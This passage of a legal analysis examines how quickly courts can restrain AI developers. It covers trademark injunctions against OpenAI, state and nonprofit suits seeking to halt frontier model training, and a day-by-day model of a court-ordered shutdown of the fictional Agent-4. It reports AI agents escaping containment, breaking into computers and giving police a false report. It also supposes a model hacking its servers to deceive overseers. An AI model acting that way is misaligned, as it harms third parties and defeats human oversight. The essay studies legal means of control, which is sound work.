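The Ninth Circuit also stressed that Thompson's order covered only the marketing and sale of products similar to IYO's, so OpenAI could use the name for anything else. A narrow order like this is easier to defend on appeal, but it restricts the defendant less. In July 2025 IYO asked Thompson to hold OpenAI in contempt for reposting the announcement of the deal (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Ive Accused of ‘Brazenly’ Violating ‘io’ Trademark Ban*, 2025). Two months later she ruled that IYO had not shown a violation (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges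 Sanctions for Website Post in ‘io’ Trademark Suit*, 2025).

In February 2026 OpenAI told Thompson that it had dropped the name, and asked her to postpone the preliminary-injunction hearing from April until January 2027. She refused. At the hearing she called it a "red flag" that OpenAI's promise seemed to last only until January 2027, about a month before the company's possible device launch. She granted the injunction on April 23, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). A judge could raise the same concern about a voluntary pause in training, since a promise that expires just before the next planned run offers little protection.

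Cameo, the other company, sells personalized videos that celebrities record for fans. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its video generator, Sora, with a feature called "cameo" that put real people's likenesses into AI-generated videos. Cameo sued on October 28 and applied for a TRO on October 30. Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted it 22 days later, on November 21, and gave her reasons in *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025).

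OpenAI did not dispute that it was using the same word. Lee found that an AI-generated birthday message from a celebrity might look just like one the celebrity had recorded for Cameo. Cameo cited some mistaken social-media tags and at least one misdirected customer inquiry as evidence that people had actually confused the two services. Lee gave this evidence little weight because there was not much of it, but Cameo did not need to prove actual confusion to show that confusion was likely.

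She also explained that federal courts in the western states still use a form of sliding scale despite *Winter*. A plaintiff there can win an order with only "serious questions" about the legal claim if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. Irreparable harm must still be likely. This should help a plaintiff with a new legal theory about AI and solid evidence of harm.

OpenAI asked Lee to require a large bond but proposed no amount and offered no evidence of what it would lose, so she required no bond. A frontier developer facing a halt to training would surely give the court figures.

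In December Lee extended the TRO by 45 days because she needed more time to decide on a longer order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit*, 2025). She granted the preliminary injunction on February 14, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). The TRO had come quickly, but the injunction came 107 days after Cameo's application, which is close to the average LegalMetric found for trademark cases in Arizona. OpenAI appealed but then shut down Sora in March and dropped the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown*, 2026).

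### Song lyrics and training

Lee had already refused a request to restrict training. Universal Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, accusing it of using and distributing at least 500 songs without permission. They wanted a preliminary injunction to stop the company from training Claude on their lyrics. Lee's ruling came in 2025, more than a year after they sued.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*, the judge found the publishers' request too broad and saw no proof that Anthropic's use of the lyrics was doing irreparable harm. She said the publishers were in effect asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled whether such training is fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A later payment can also usually make up for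 missing license fees.

In January, before the ruling, the publishers did get a narrower agreement, in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing copyrighted material and to respond quickly to their complaints. The agreement dealt with what Claude tells its users, where a violation is easy to spot. The publishers still had no order on how Anthropic trains the model.

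### Plaintiffs who wait

A plaintiff who waits too long to ask for emergency relief can lose it. On July 29, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images. The law was due to take effect in three days, and the governor had signed it nearly three months earlier. Judge Donovan Frank refused a TRO two days after the filing, writing that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate", according to Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page. Techdirt found this a bit odd, since xAI faced fines of $500,000 for each use and companies often challenge new laws at the last minute.

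Lee was more patient with Cameo and found no unnecessary delay. OpenAI said Cameo had waited a full month after Sora's new version came out, but Cameo had spent part of that time asking OpenAI to change the name, and it sued six days after OpenAI refused. Someone who wants to stop a developer should probably write to it at once, set a short deadline and have the lawsuit ready when it passes. Florida also waited before going to court, but it could point to evidence that came out in the meantime, whereas xAI could have read the Minnesota law on the day it passed.

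Delay can count against a defendant too. Thompson refused to postpone the IYO hearing partly because OpenAI had waited more than six months after acquiring io Products to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026).

### Why some of these orders came quickly

The table counts days from the request for an order unless it says otherwise.

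| Order sought | Days to ruling | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe*: TRO to keep a user's account suspended and hand over records | 3 | Granted, apparently in part | Not reported; OpenAI had already suspended the account |
| *IYO*: TRO against the name "io" | 11 | Granted | Nearly identical names for similar products |
| *IYO*: preliminary injunction against the name | 307 after the TRO | Granted | Likely infringement; the judge doubted OpenAI's promise to drop the name |
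| *Cameo*: TRO against the name "Cameo" | 22 | Granted | Identical names for videos that may look the same |
| *Cameo*: preliminary injunction against the name | 107 | Granted | Likely infringement |
| Music publishers: preliminary injunction against training on their lyrics | More than a year after the lawsuit | Refused | Too broad; no proof of irreparable harm |
| xAI: TRO against a Minnesota law | 2 | Refused | xAI waited nearly three months |

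The three quick successes were all narrow orders. Each covered one account or one name, and an official at OpenAI could have read it and known what to do that afternoon. The publishers' request was wider, and Lee gave that as a reason for refusing it.

Complying also cost OpenAI little. Doe's lawyers argued that suspending one account costs the company nothing and takes "the click of a button". OpenAI renamed the Sora feature "Characters" after Lee's TRO, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI must stop using ‘Cameo’ term, judge rules* (2026). It had no io device to rename. An order to stop a training run would cost a developer more, because expensive chips would be sitting idle within minutes.

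Clear evidence explains the two trademark orders better than it explains *Doe*. Anyone can compare two names, but whether OpenAI's negligence caused a man to stalk someone is a hard question, and Kahn can hardly have settled it over a weekend. He may not have needed to under California's sliding scale, since Doe stood to suffer far more than OpenAI. This could give some encouragement to a plaintiff with an uncertain case about a dangerous model, but only if the requested order would place little burden on the defendant.

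Trademark law offers another explanation. Under a federal statute (15 U.S.C. § 1116(a)), courts presume irreparable harm if a trademark owner is likely to win, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Both the Ninth Circuit and Lee cited it, though Lee said Cameo would have met the requirement without it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe gets no such presumption, and irreparable harm is probably the hardest thing for them to prove. Congress or a state legislature could create a similar presumption for certain kinds of dangerous AI training.

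These cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Three judges in one part of California decided all four of the cases against AI developers, and Lee decided two of them. The lyrics case also differed from the others in that the order would have been broader and more costly, the law was unsettled, and the publishers had no presumption of harm. Any one of those differences might have been enough for Lee to refuse the order.

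## Two requests that courts stop frontier AI development

In the fall of 2026, plaintiffs asked two state courts to restrict the development of new AI models, which goes much further than suspending a user account or changing a product name. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless an independent third party approves. Four nonprofits want a judge in San Francisco to stop five groups of companies from developing or deploying new models at all. News outlets had reported no ruling on Florida's request by late October, and the nonprofits filed their suit only on November 12.

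### Florida's lawsuit and its detour through federal court

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 in state court in Highlands County. His office had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The complaint had ten counts, all under Florida law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. They included deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (conduct that harms the health, safety or property of a whole community). In one count, Uthmeier accused OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, which the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids.

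OpenAI used that count to move the case to federal court, a step called removal. A defendant can remove a case that the plaintiff could have filed in federal court, usually because the claim depends on federal law or because the two sides are citizens of different states. The second ground was not available, since a state does not count as a citizen of itself. Removal takes effect as soon as the defendant files the notices, and the state judge must then stop work on the case. If the plaintiff objects, a federal judge decides whether the case belongs in federal court or should be sent back to state court (remanded).

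OpenAI argued that applying the children's privacy law to AI was a new question of federal law. Florida replied that it was suing only under its own consumer-protection statute and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida also called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). Judge Cannon sent the case back to state court. Mealey's reported her decision on September 10, so she may have made it a little earlier (*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

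| Date in 2026 | Days after Florida sued | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 0 | Florida sues in Highlands County |
| July 2 | 31 | OpenAI removes the case |
| July 10 | 39 | Florida asks for remand |
| July 31 | 60 | Both sides finish their briefs on remand |
| September 10 at the latest | 101 | Cannon remands the case |
| September 28 | 119 | Florida asks for a temporary injunction |
| Late October | About 150 | No ruling reported |

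Florida therefore lost up to 70 days to removal. A delay that long could use up all the time available after the leak in *AI 2027*.

Removing a case to federal court costs a defendant very little. A federal judge can make the defendant pay the other side's legal fees for the removal, but normally only if it had no objectively reasonable ground for removing the case. OpenAI pointed to three similar lawsuits by states, against Meta, TikTok and Discord, in which federal judges sent the case back to state court but refused to award fees. A remand order usually can't be appealed, which prevents a second round of delay. However, defendants who say they acted under the direction of a federal officer can appeal, and a developer with defense contracts might try to use this exception.

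Removal doesn't explain all of Florida's delay. The state could have asked for an injunction on June 1, a month before OpenAI removed the case. An injunction from a state judge stays in force after removal until the federal judge changes it, although an order issued without notice can't outlast the time limits in Rule 65. A federal judge can also issue a short-term order to keep things as they are while deciding whether the case belongs in federal court. But the Hugging Face break-in didn't happen until July, and before then the state had much less reason to ask for a halt to training. A plaintiff who already has the evidence should try to get the order before the defendant has time to remove the case.

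### What Florida's motion would forbid

The 39-page motion covers five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* and WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), it asks the judge to forbid OpenAI, until the case ends, from:

- developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
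- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without proper notice, parental consent and age checks;
- describing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, or failing to warn users at each login that it is not;
- letting ChatGPT claim human feelings or consciousness, or use first-person language;
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the first item would affect training. It goes well beyond the main requests in the June complaint, as described by Tom's Hardware: a permanent injunction against collecting young children's data, a finding that distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, and civil penalties. OpenAI could object that a temporary injunction should not give the state more than it could win at trial.

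The motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents, including an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health portal. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion also argues that the defendants have in effect endorsed the injunction, because they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request.

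If Altman had agreed, the judge could probably have issued the order within days, without a dispute over evidence or jurisdiction. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had already paused training its most capable models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". OpenAI resumed training within three days. Pusateri also said OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is a reasonable objection to the motion.

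The latest account of the case, a Wall Street Journal report from late October carried by Hindustan Times, describes the motion but doesn't mention a ruling. A wait of a month or more isn't unusual for such a motion, but it is long given the state's claim that OpenAI's product may end civilization.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five groups of companies

The plaintiffs in the San Francisco case are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities, and two SpaceX companies that develop AI.

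Their only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Breaking almost any other law can count as "unlawful", so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce rules written for other purposes. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction and sometimes their money back, but not damages.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies build systems they don't understand and can't reliably control, and keep making them more capable. It starts with the Hugging Face break-in and four later incidents, all involving models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The later incidents include AI agents trying to hack a university library and giving the Philadelphia police a false report. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze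 new models* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies break the law by endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computers. That wording closely resembles California's definition of a public nuisance, so the plaintiffs are probably relying on nuisance law for the "unlawful" part of the claim.

The plaintiffs also object to the companies' plans, warning that systems as smart as humans, able to learn and manage tasks on their own, could lead to a permanent loss of control. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, complains that the companies "are now handing over AI research and development to AI itself," according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, which reprinted the plaintiffs' press release. People have so little time in *AI 2027* because AI takes over this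 research.

ABC News describes the requested order as a ban on developing or deploying new AI models, while the press release refers to freezing "the most advanced AI systems". The difference is important because Google trains many small models, for example to filter spam, that a judge would have little reason to stop.

The plaintiffs do not appear to have asked for a TRO or a preliminary injunction. ABC News, the press release and *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) describe only a complaint. The injunction that a complaint asks for normally comes at the end of the case, after a trial or a ruling that makes a trial unnecessary, and that could take years.

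The nonprofits could still file such a motion. They may be waiting because an early loss would hurt the rest of the case, or because they want the companies' internal documents first. But they say disaster could be close, so a judge may ask why they waited, a question xAI could not answer in Minnesota.

The companies may also try to remove the case to federal court. Most of them have their headquarters in California, and a defendant sued in its home state generally can't remove a case just because the plaintiff comes from another state. They would need to show that the claim depends on federal law. If the nonprofits rely on the federal law against computer break-ins, the companies could make much the same argument that failed for OpenAI in Florida, and delay the case by some weeks while a judge considered it.

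### Who is allowed to sue

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were doubtful about lawsuits to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Standing is an obvious problem for private plaintiffs.

In 2004, California voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people and groups that have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers each company's models create. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court required that the spending serve the group's existing mission and be separate from the lawsuit.

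This gives the nonprofits a fair chance, but they will have to offer specific evidence. Heat Initiative could show, for instance, that its staff dropped a planned campaign in order to help parents deal with a new chatbot. General spending on warnings about superintelligence would be weaker evidence, and the companies will say that campaigning against AI is some of these groups' ordinary work. The plaintiffs would also have to connect some of their spending to each of the five developers.

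They would probably fail the federal standing test. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group can't create standing by spending money to oppose what the defendant does. This could help them stay in state court, because a federal judge who found that they lacked standing would have to send the case back.

Florida does not have to show that it was injured, because its trade-practices law allows the attorney general to seek an injunction on the public's behalf. California's law gives its attorney general and district attorneys a similar power. If a judge dismissed the nonprofits' case for lack of standing, one of those officials could bring almost the same claim the next day. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI subpoenas in June, but none of its members had sued by late August, according to Tom's Hardware.

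### Harm that is uncertain but vast

Uthmeier argues that he does not have to prove irreparable harm, because when a statute expressly lets the state ask for an injunction, the state only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning. This kind of argument has good support, since judges often presume that a violation harms the public if the legislature has authorized an injunction against it. California follows a milder version. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

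Even with this argument, Florida must still show that OpenAI is probably breaking the law. That may not be hard for some of the requests. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT is safe and its own records show otherwise, a judge can recognize a deceptive practice. It is much harder to see how training a model that nobody has bought yet deceives or cheats a consumer. The judge could easily grant the orders about children and advertising and refuse the one about development.

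The nonprofits get no such presumption. If they asked for a preliminary injunction, they would surely rely on California's sliding scale and emphasize the size of the possible disaster. The companies could object that this argument, like Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article, would let even a tiny chance of disaster justify almost any order. The nonprofits can reply that the chance isn't tiny, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

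But Amodei's estimate covered the whole future of AI. If, for illustration, the 25 percent were spread evenly over the next 20 generations of models, each generation would carry a risk of about 1.4 percent, and a judge asked to stop only the next one would be weighing that much smaller figure. The plaintiffs can address the whole 25 percent by asking for a freeze on all new models, but the wider the order, the more it costs the companies and the more reluctant a judge will be to grant it.

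The break-ins are a different kind of evidence because they have already happened. They could persuade a judge that the companies harm other people's property, but the harm so far is nowhere near human extinction, so the judge might only order the companies to isolate test systems better and report escapes immediately. The plaintiffs would answer that the companies can't contain their models even when they try. OpenAI's experience supports this, since an agent escaped again in September after the company had spent weeks improving its controls. I expect that argument to justify strict limits on testing agents, but it doesn't obviously justify stopping every new model at five companies, including three whose models caused none of the incidents described at the start of the complaint.

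### The executives' own warnings

Both suits use the defendants' words against them. The table gives the main examples, most of them from the nonprofits' complaint.

| Developer | Warning | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | The statement is 11 years old |
| OpenAI | Altman told the UN in September 2026 that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can control them | OpenAI believes it can make that case |
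| Anthropic | Amodei's estimate of about 25 percent | He was guessing about the whole future of AI |
| Anthropic | Its November 2026 filing for a stock offering says insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident | Such filings list every conceivable risk |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction" | He did not say which company's AI would cause it |
| Google | A 2025 paper from its DeepMind laboratory discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | The paper was research on how to prevent them |
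| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the need to make sure "humanity maintains control over superintelligence" | He was stating a goal |

Courts generally let a plaintiff use a party's own statements against it, so the companies probably can't keep most of these out of evidence. They can still dispute what the statements prove, because a chief executive's prediction isn't a measurement and Altman's opinion isn't an admission by Google. Amodei also told CBS News that the probability of something bad is "very low" if companies build AI in the right way (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Anthropic would say that it is building AI that way.

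Florida has newer and more specific statements. Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like* and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He added that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. His statement is better evidence than Altman's old remarks because Christiano can see what the company is doing now. The motion also quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September. His social media posts would carry little weight on their own, but a sworn statement about what he saw inside OpenAI could be valuable.

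Altman's statement at the UN may be the most useful, because it describes a test the company could take. A judge could order OpenAI to file, within a week, its "extremely strong case" that people can control its next model, without having to estimate the chance of extinction. If the filing were weak, Florida would have much better grounds for stopping the run.

Judges have one good reason to be careful with this evidence: if a frank warning can shut down a company, executives will stop giving them, and the public will know less about the danger. The plaintiffs can answer that a company that sincerely believes it may kill everyone should not escape an order because it was honest. I think both points are right, and a judge could accommodate both by relying mainly on test results and incident records and treating the warnings as a reason to demand them.

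### Work done in other states

OpenAI trains its models outside Florida, and under the trade-practices law that Florida relies on, an injunction is "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware doubted that the order would have any force outside the state.

An injunction binds a person or company, so a court with power over a company can sometimes tell it what to do outside the state. In *New Jersey v. City of New York* (1931), the US Supreme Court ordered New York City to stop dumping garbage that washed up on New Jersey's beaches, and held that the location of the dumping did not matter. Florida could argue that an AI agent that breaks into computers in Miami from outside the state is a similar nuisance. But New Jersey could point to the garbage on its beaches, while Florida would have to show that the next training run is likely to harm people in Florida, and most of the incidents it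 cites happened elsewhere.

In the federal court, Altman reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally, even if they have jurisdiction over the company.

A judge who was unsure could bar OpenAI from offering any new model in Florida until an outsider had approved it. The order would apply only within the state, and OpenAI would lose a large market if it refused. But the order would not cover a model that OpenAI used only internally, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027* or the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

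California's courts are in a better position because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters in the state, and the people who design and direct the training presumably work mostly there. The companies might still cite *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). In that case, the California Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law did not cover unpaid overtime that nonresidents worked in other states, even though Oracle had made the decision about their pay in California. By the same logic, a developer could argue that the conduct at issue takes place in a Texas data center. The nonprofits would reply that engineers in San Francisco control the training run throughout, and that an escaped agent can do damage in California within seconds.

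### Federal law

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule called preemption. In the Florida case, Judge Cannon rejected only "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over a subject so thoroughly that even a state-law claim belongs in federal court. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defense in Highlands County.

The argument that federal law overrides state law has little support so far, because Congress has not passed a general law on AI development. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of separate state rules. But the order told his administration to work with Congress on that standard, and a president cannot cancel a state's consumer law by announcing a policy. The order suggests that the Justice Department might support the companies,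 which could matter if a case reached the Supreme Court.

The companies can also argue that the Constitution does not let one state decide how the whole country develops AI. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, even though most of those farmers were in other states. But California can still defend a rule about what is sold in the state more easily than a ban on what a company builds in Texas.

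Congress could pass a law that gives judges a clear standard for dangerous training, or one that sets weak rules and forbids states to add stronger ones. Democrats won control of Congress in November and want to regulate AI, according to ABC News.

### The bond and the inspectors

Florida judges may grant the state an injunction without a bond, and California exempts its public bodies from posting one, but the nonprofits have no such exemption. If they win a preliminary injunction, the judge must require security, and the defendants, five of the world's richest technology companies, would claim losses from idle chips and delayed products that no advocacy group could cover. The plaintiffs could ask for a small bond and point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm they want to prevent. That is a good argument, but a judge would probably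 still want a substantial sum, because the bond is meant to protect the defendants if the order was wrong. A final injunction after trial needs no bond, which may help explain why the nonprofits have so far asked only for a final injunction.

Someone would also have to check that the companies obeyed. Florida's request has an advantage here, because a third party would examine the models instead of the judge. But news reports on the motion don't say who that would be, who would choose them or what standard they would apply. The meaning of "developing" is also unclear. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether it may fix a security flaw in an existing model, or run a small experiment whose results it will later use in a large one. A judge could define the term by the amount of computing power used in a single run, which inspectors can measure, and appoint a technical expert to settle disputes.

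Compliance with the nonprofits' freeze would be easier to check, since inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish approved training from forbidden training. It is less clear when the freeze would end. According to the press release in Orlando Advocate, Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants development to stay frozen until people can control AI and the public has "a say and a stake in its future", but a judge can't test whether the public has such a stake.

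California judges sometimes refuse to hear claims under the Unfair Competition Law that would turn them into regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court declined to decide whether a chain of nursing homes employed enough nurses, partly because a state agency could do it better. The companies will probably make the same argument about AI and add that California's legislature has already passed a law on the most advanced models without banning them. The plaintiffs can answer that no agency has the job of approving or stopping a training run, so nobody will act if the court refuses. I think this is a strong argument for an order requiring outside testing, which a court could oversee with expert help, but the companies have the better argument against an indefinite freeze on an industry.

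### Competitors who keep training

An order in the Florida case would stop only OpenAI, and its competitors could hire its engineers and perhaps release an equally dangerous model a few months later. Uthmeier could sue those companies too, but each might remove its case to federal court, as OpenAI did.

The nonprofits deal with much of this problem by suing five groups of companies together. But Chinese developers, and any American company outside the case, could still train models. If any of these developers were only two months behind, like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, a one-year freeze would mostly change who reached the dangerous model first. The plaintiffs could fairly reply that two months might be enough to test Agent-4, and that the companies should not be allowed to endanger people just because someone else might later.

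A court order could also help companies that want to slow down together avoid antitrust claims. On September 18 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court, CBS News reported, claiming that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow development after Amodei published an essay calling for it. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, and that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Companies that stopped because a judge ordered each of them to would not be making an agreement with one another. An executive who wants a pause but fears both competitors and antitrust lawsuits might therefore hope to lose the San Francisco case.

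## A leaked warning taken to court, day by day

In *AI 2027*, nobody sues OpenBrain after the New York Times publishes the memo about Agent-4. Suppose California's attorney general sued and asked a judge to stop OpenBrain from training Agent-4 further or using it internally. California would be a sensible place to sue because OpenBrain's staff work in a San Francisco office and the state's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction on the public's behalf.

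The time to an effective halt, in days, is the sum of four periods:

T = L + P + O + C

L is the time the attorney general takes to learn of the danger, P the time to prepare and file the case, O the time to obtain an order, and C the time to secure compliance. The clock starts on the day of the leak. The halt takes effect when Agent-4 stops running, which may be well after a judge signs the order.

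### The first four days

On the fastest path, the attorney general reads the article the day it appears, so L is zero. The state then needs sworn evidence. The newspaper article doesn't qualify, so the whistleblower or another member of OpenBrain's safety team would have to sign a sworn statement, perhaps at the risk of prosecution if the memo is classified. Jane Doe's lawyers applied for a TRO two days after first contacting OpenAI, so the state could perhaps file on day 2.

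A judge could hear both sides on day 3. OpenBrain's best practical argument would be that Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so switching it off would help Chinese spies. The state could answer that OpenBrain's own safety researchers want to bring back Agent-3, which could take over the work. The judge might allow a day for the handover, and OpenBrain would switch off Agent-4 on day 4. The shutdown is physically plausible because, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, officials and the company agreed in August to install an emergency shutdown system in the data centers.

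The order's wording would matter a great deal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, recounts how a federal judge blocked the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that the Interior Department imposed after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster. The department withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge found the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction covered only the first ban. An order that named only Agent-4 would leave a similar gap, since OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. The state should ask the judge to cover any model that Agent-4 helped to build.

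Inspectors would also need to check the shutdown without relying on OpenBrain's screens. AI 2027 says in a note that Agent-4 could probably hack the servers it runs on and control what the staff see. An inspector measuring power use inside the data center with a meter would be harder to fool.

### OpenBrain's replies

OpenBrain would try to move the case to federal court. It could argue that it was acting under the direction of federal officers, and that argument would have more support than OpenAI's privacy argument had in Florida. OpenBrain works for the Defense Department, its researchers need security clearances, and after the leak the White House puts officials on a joint committee that manages the company. The attorney general would do better to file before that committee exists.

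If the state judge had already signed an order, it would remain in effect after the case moved to federal court. If not, the state should ask the federal judge for a TRO the same day, rather than first arguing about which court should hear the case, as Florida did.

OpenBrain would also ask an appeals court for an administrative stay, which could allow Agent-4 to run again within hours. In the deportation-flights case, Judge Boasberg's orders remained in force for the ten days that the D.C. Circuit took to decide whether to suspend them. An administrative stay would have suspended them during that time.

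### Three paths

The numbers in the table come from the decided cases where possible. "Observed" means a step took that long in a real dispute, though usually a different kind of dispute. "Assumed" means no case supplies the number.

| Period | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: learn of the danger | 0, assumed | 0, assumed | 36, observed: from OpenAI's admission to METR's report |
| P: prepare and file | 2, observed: *Doe* | 10, observed: Anthropic | 33, observed: from METR's report to Florida's motion |
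| O: removal | 0, assumed | 3, assumed | 70 at most, observed: Florida |
| O: ruling | 1, observed: the hydrogen bomb TRO | 17, observed: Anthropic's injunction | 60, observed: federal average |
| C: stay | 0, assumed | 10, observed length; the suspension is assumed | 28, observed length: Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit; the suspension is assumed |
| C: shutdown | 1, assumed | 5, observed: OpenAI's main research model | 9, observed: the last version OpenAI found |
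| **T: total days** | **4** | **45** | **236** |

The scenario allows 31 to 91 days after the leak, so the fast path finishes with at least 27 days to spare. The typical path finishes in time if people keep control until December 31. If they lose it on December 1, the typical path finishes in time only if the Times publishes before October 17. The slow path ends in late May or June 2028. By then, Agent-5 controls almost all of OpenBrain's computing power and officials nearly always accept its advice, so an order would probably achieve nothing.

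An earlier tip would help the typical path more than a slightly faster judge would. If a researcher had taken the memo to the attorney general on the day the safety team circulated it, the state would have had 62 to 121 days, so 45 days would have been quick enough in every version.

The answer depends most on whether the judge grants a TRO before a full hearing. If a one-day TRO replaces the 17-day ruling, the typical path falls to 29 days and fits even the shortest window. No other single change of this kind shortens the path enough to fit that window. The total is 35 days without the stay and 37 with a two-day filing. A TRO also changes who suffers from later delays, because the lawyers can argue about removal and secrecy while Agent-4 is off. The judge would still have to extend or replace the order within a few weeks.

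It is also the most doubtful assumption. Judges gave quick orders against OpenAI when the orders were easy to obey, and Judge Lin put off Anthropic's request for a TRO because she wanted a fuller record. Here the memo would be disputed, and the defendant could lose its lead over China if it obeyed.

As a fallback, the state could therefore ask the court to order OpenBrain to lock the shared memory and let outsiders question the saved copies, the steps that expose Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. These steps would burden OpenBrain far less than a shutdown, and their results would be the best evidence for a longer order.

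### State secrets and classified evidence

The federal government might try to end the case by claiming that it would expose military secrets. The state-secrets privilege lets the government keep information out of a civil lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. Only the government can claim the privilege, so OpenBrain would need the administration's help. The government can join a lawsuit between others to make the claim, and in most courts it can do so at any stage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*.

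*The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces the modern rule to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a military plane crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it even to a judge. Decades later, the daughter of one of the men found the declassified report online. She and other relatives alleged that it contained nothing about secret equipment, but the courts refused to reopen the case.

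To assert the privilege against California's lawsuit, the Defense Secretary would have to consider the matter personally and make the claim in writing. The judge would then decide whether disclosing the evidence posed a reasonable danger to national security. The more California needed the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, which can include reading the documents alone in chambers. But once the judge accepts the claim, the privilege is absolute, however much California needs the evidence.

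What happens next varies from court to court. Some judges let the case continue without the secret evidence. Elsea and Liu describe three situations in which a judge may dismiss it:

- the plaintiff cannot prove its case without the secrets;
- the defendant cannot present a valid defense without them;
- the secrets are so central that any trial would risk exposing them.

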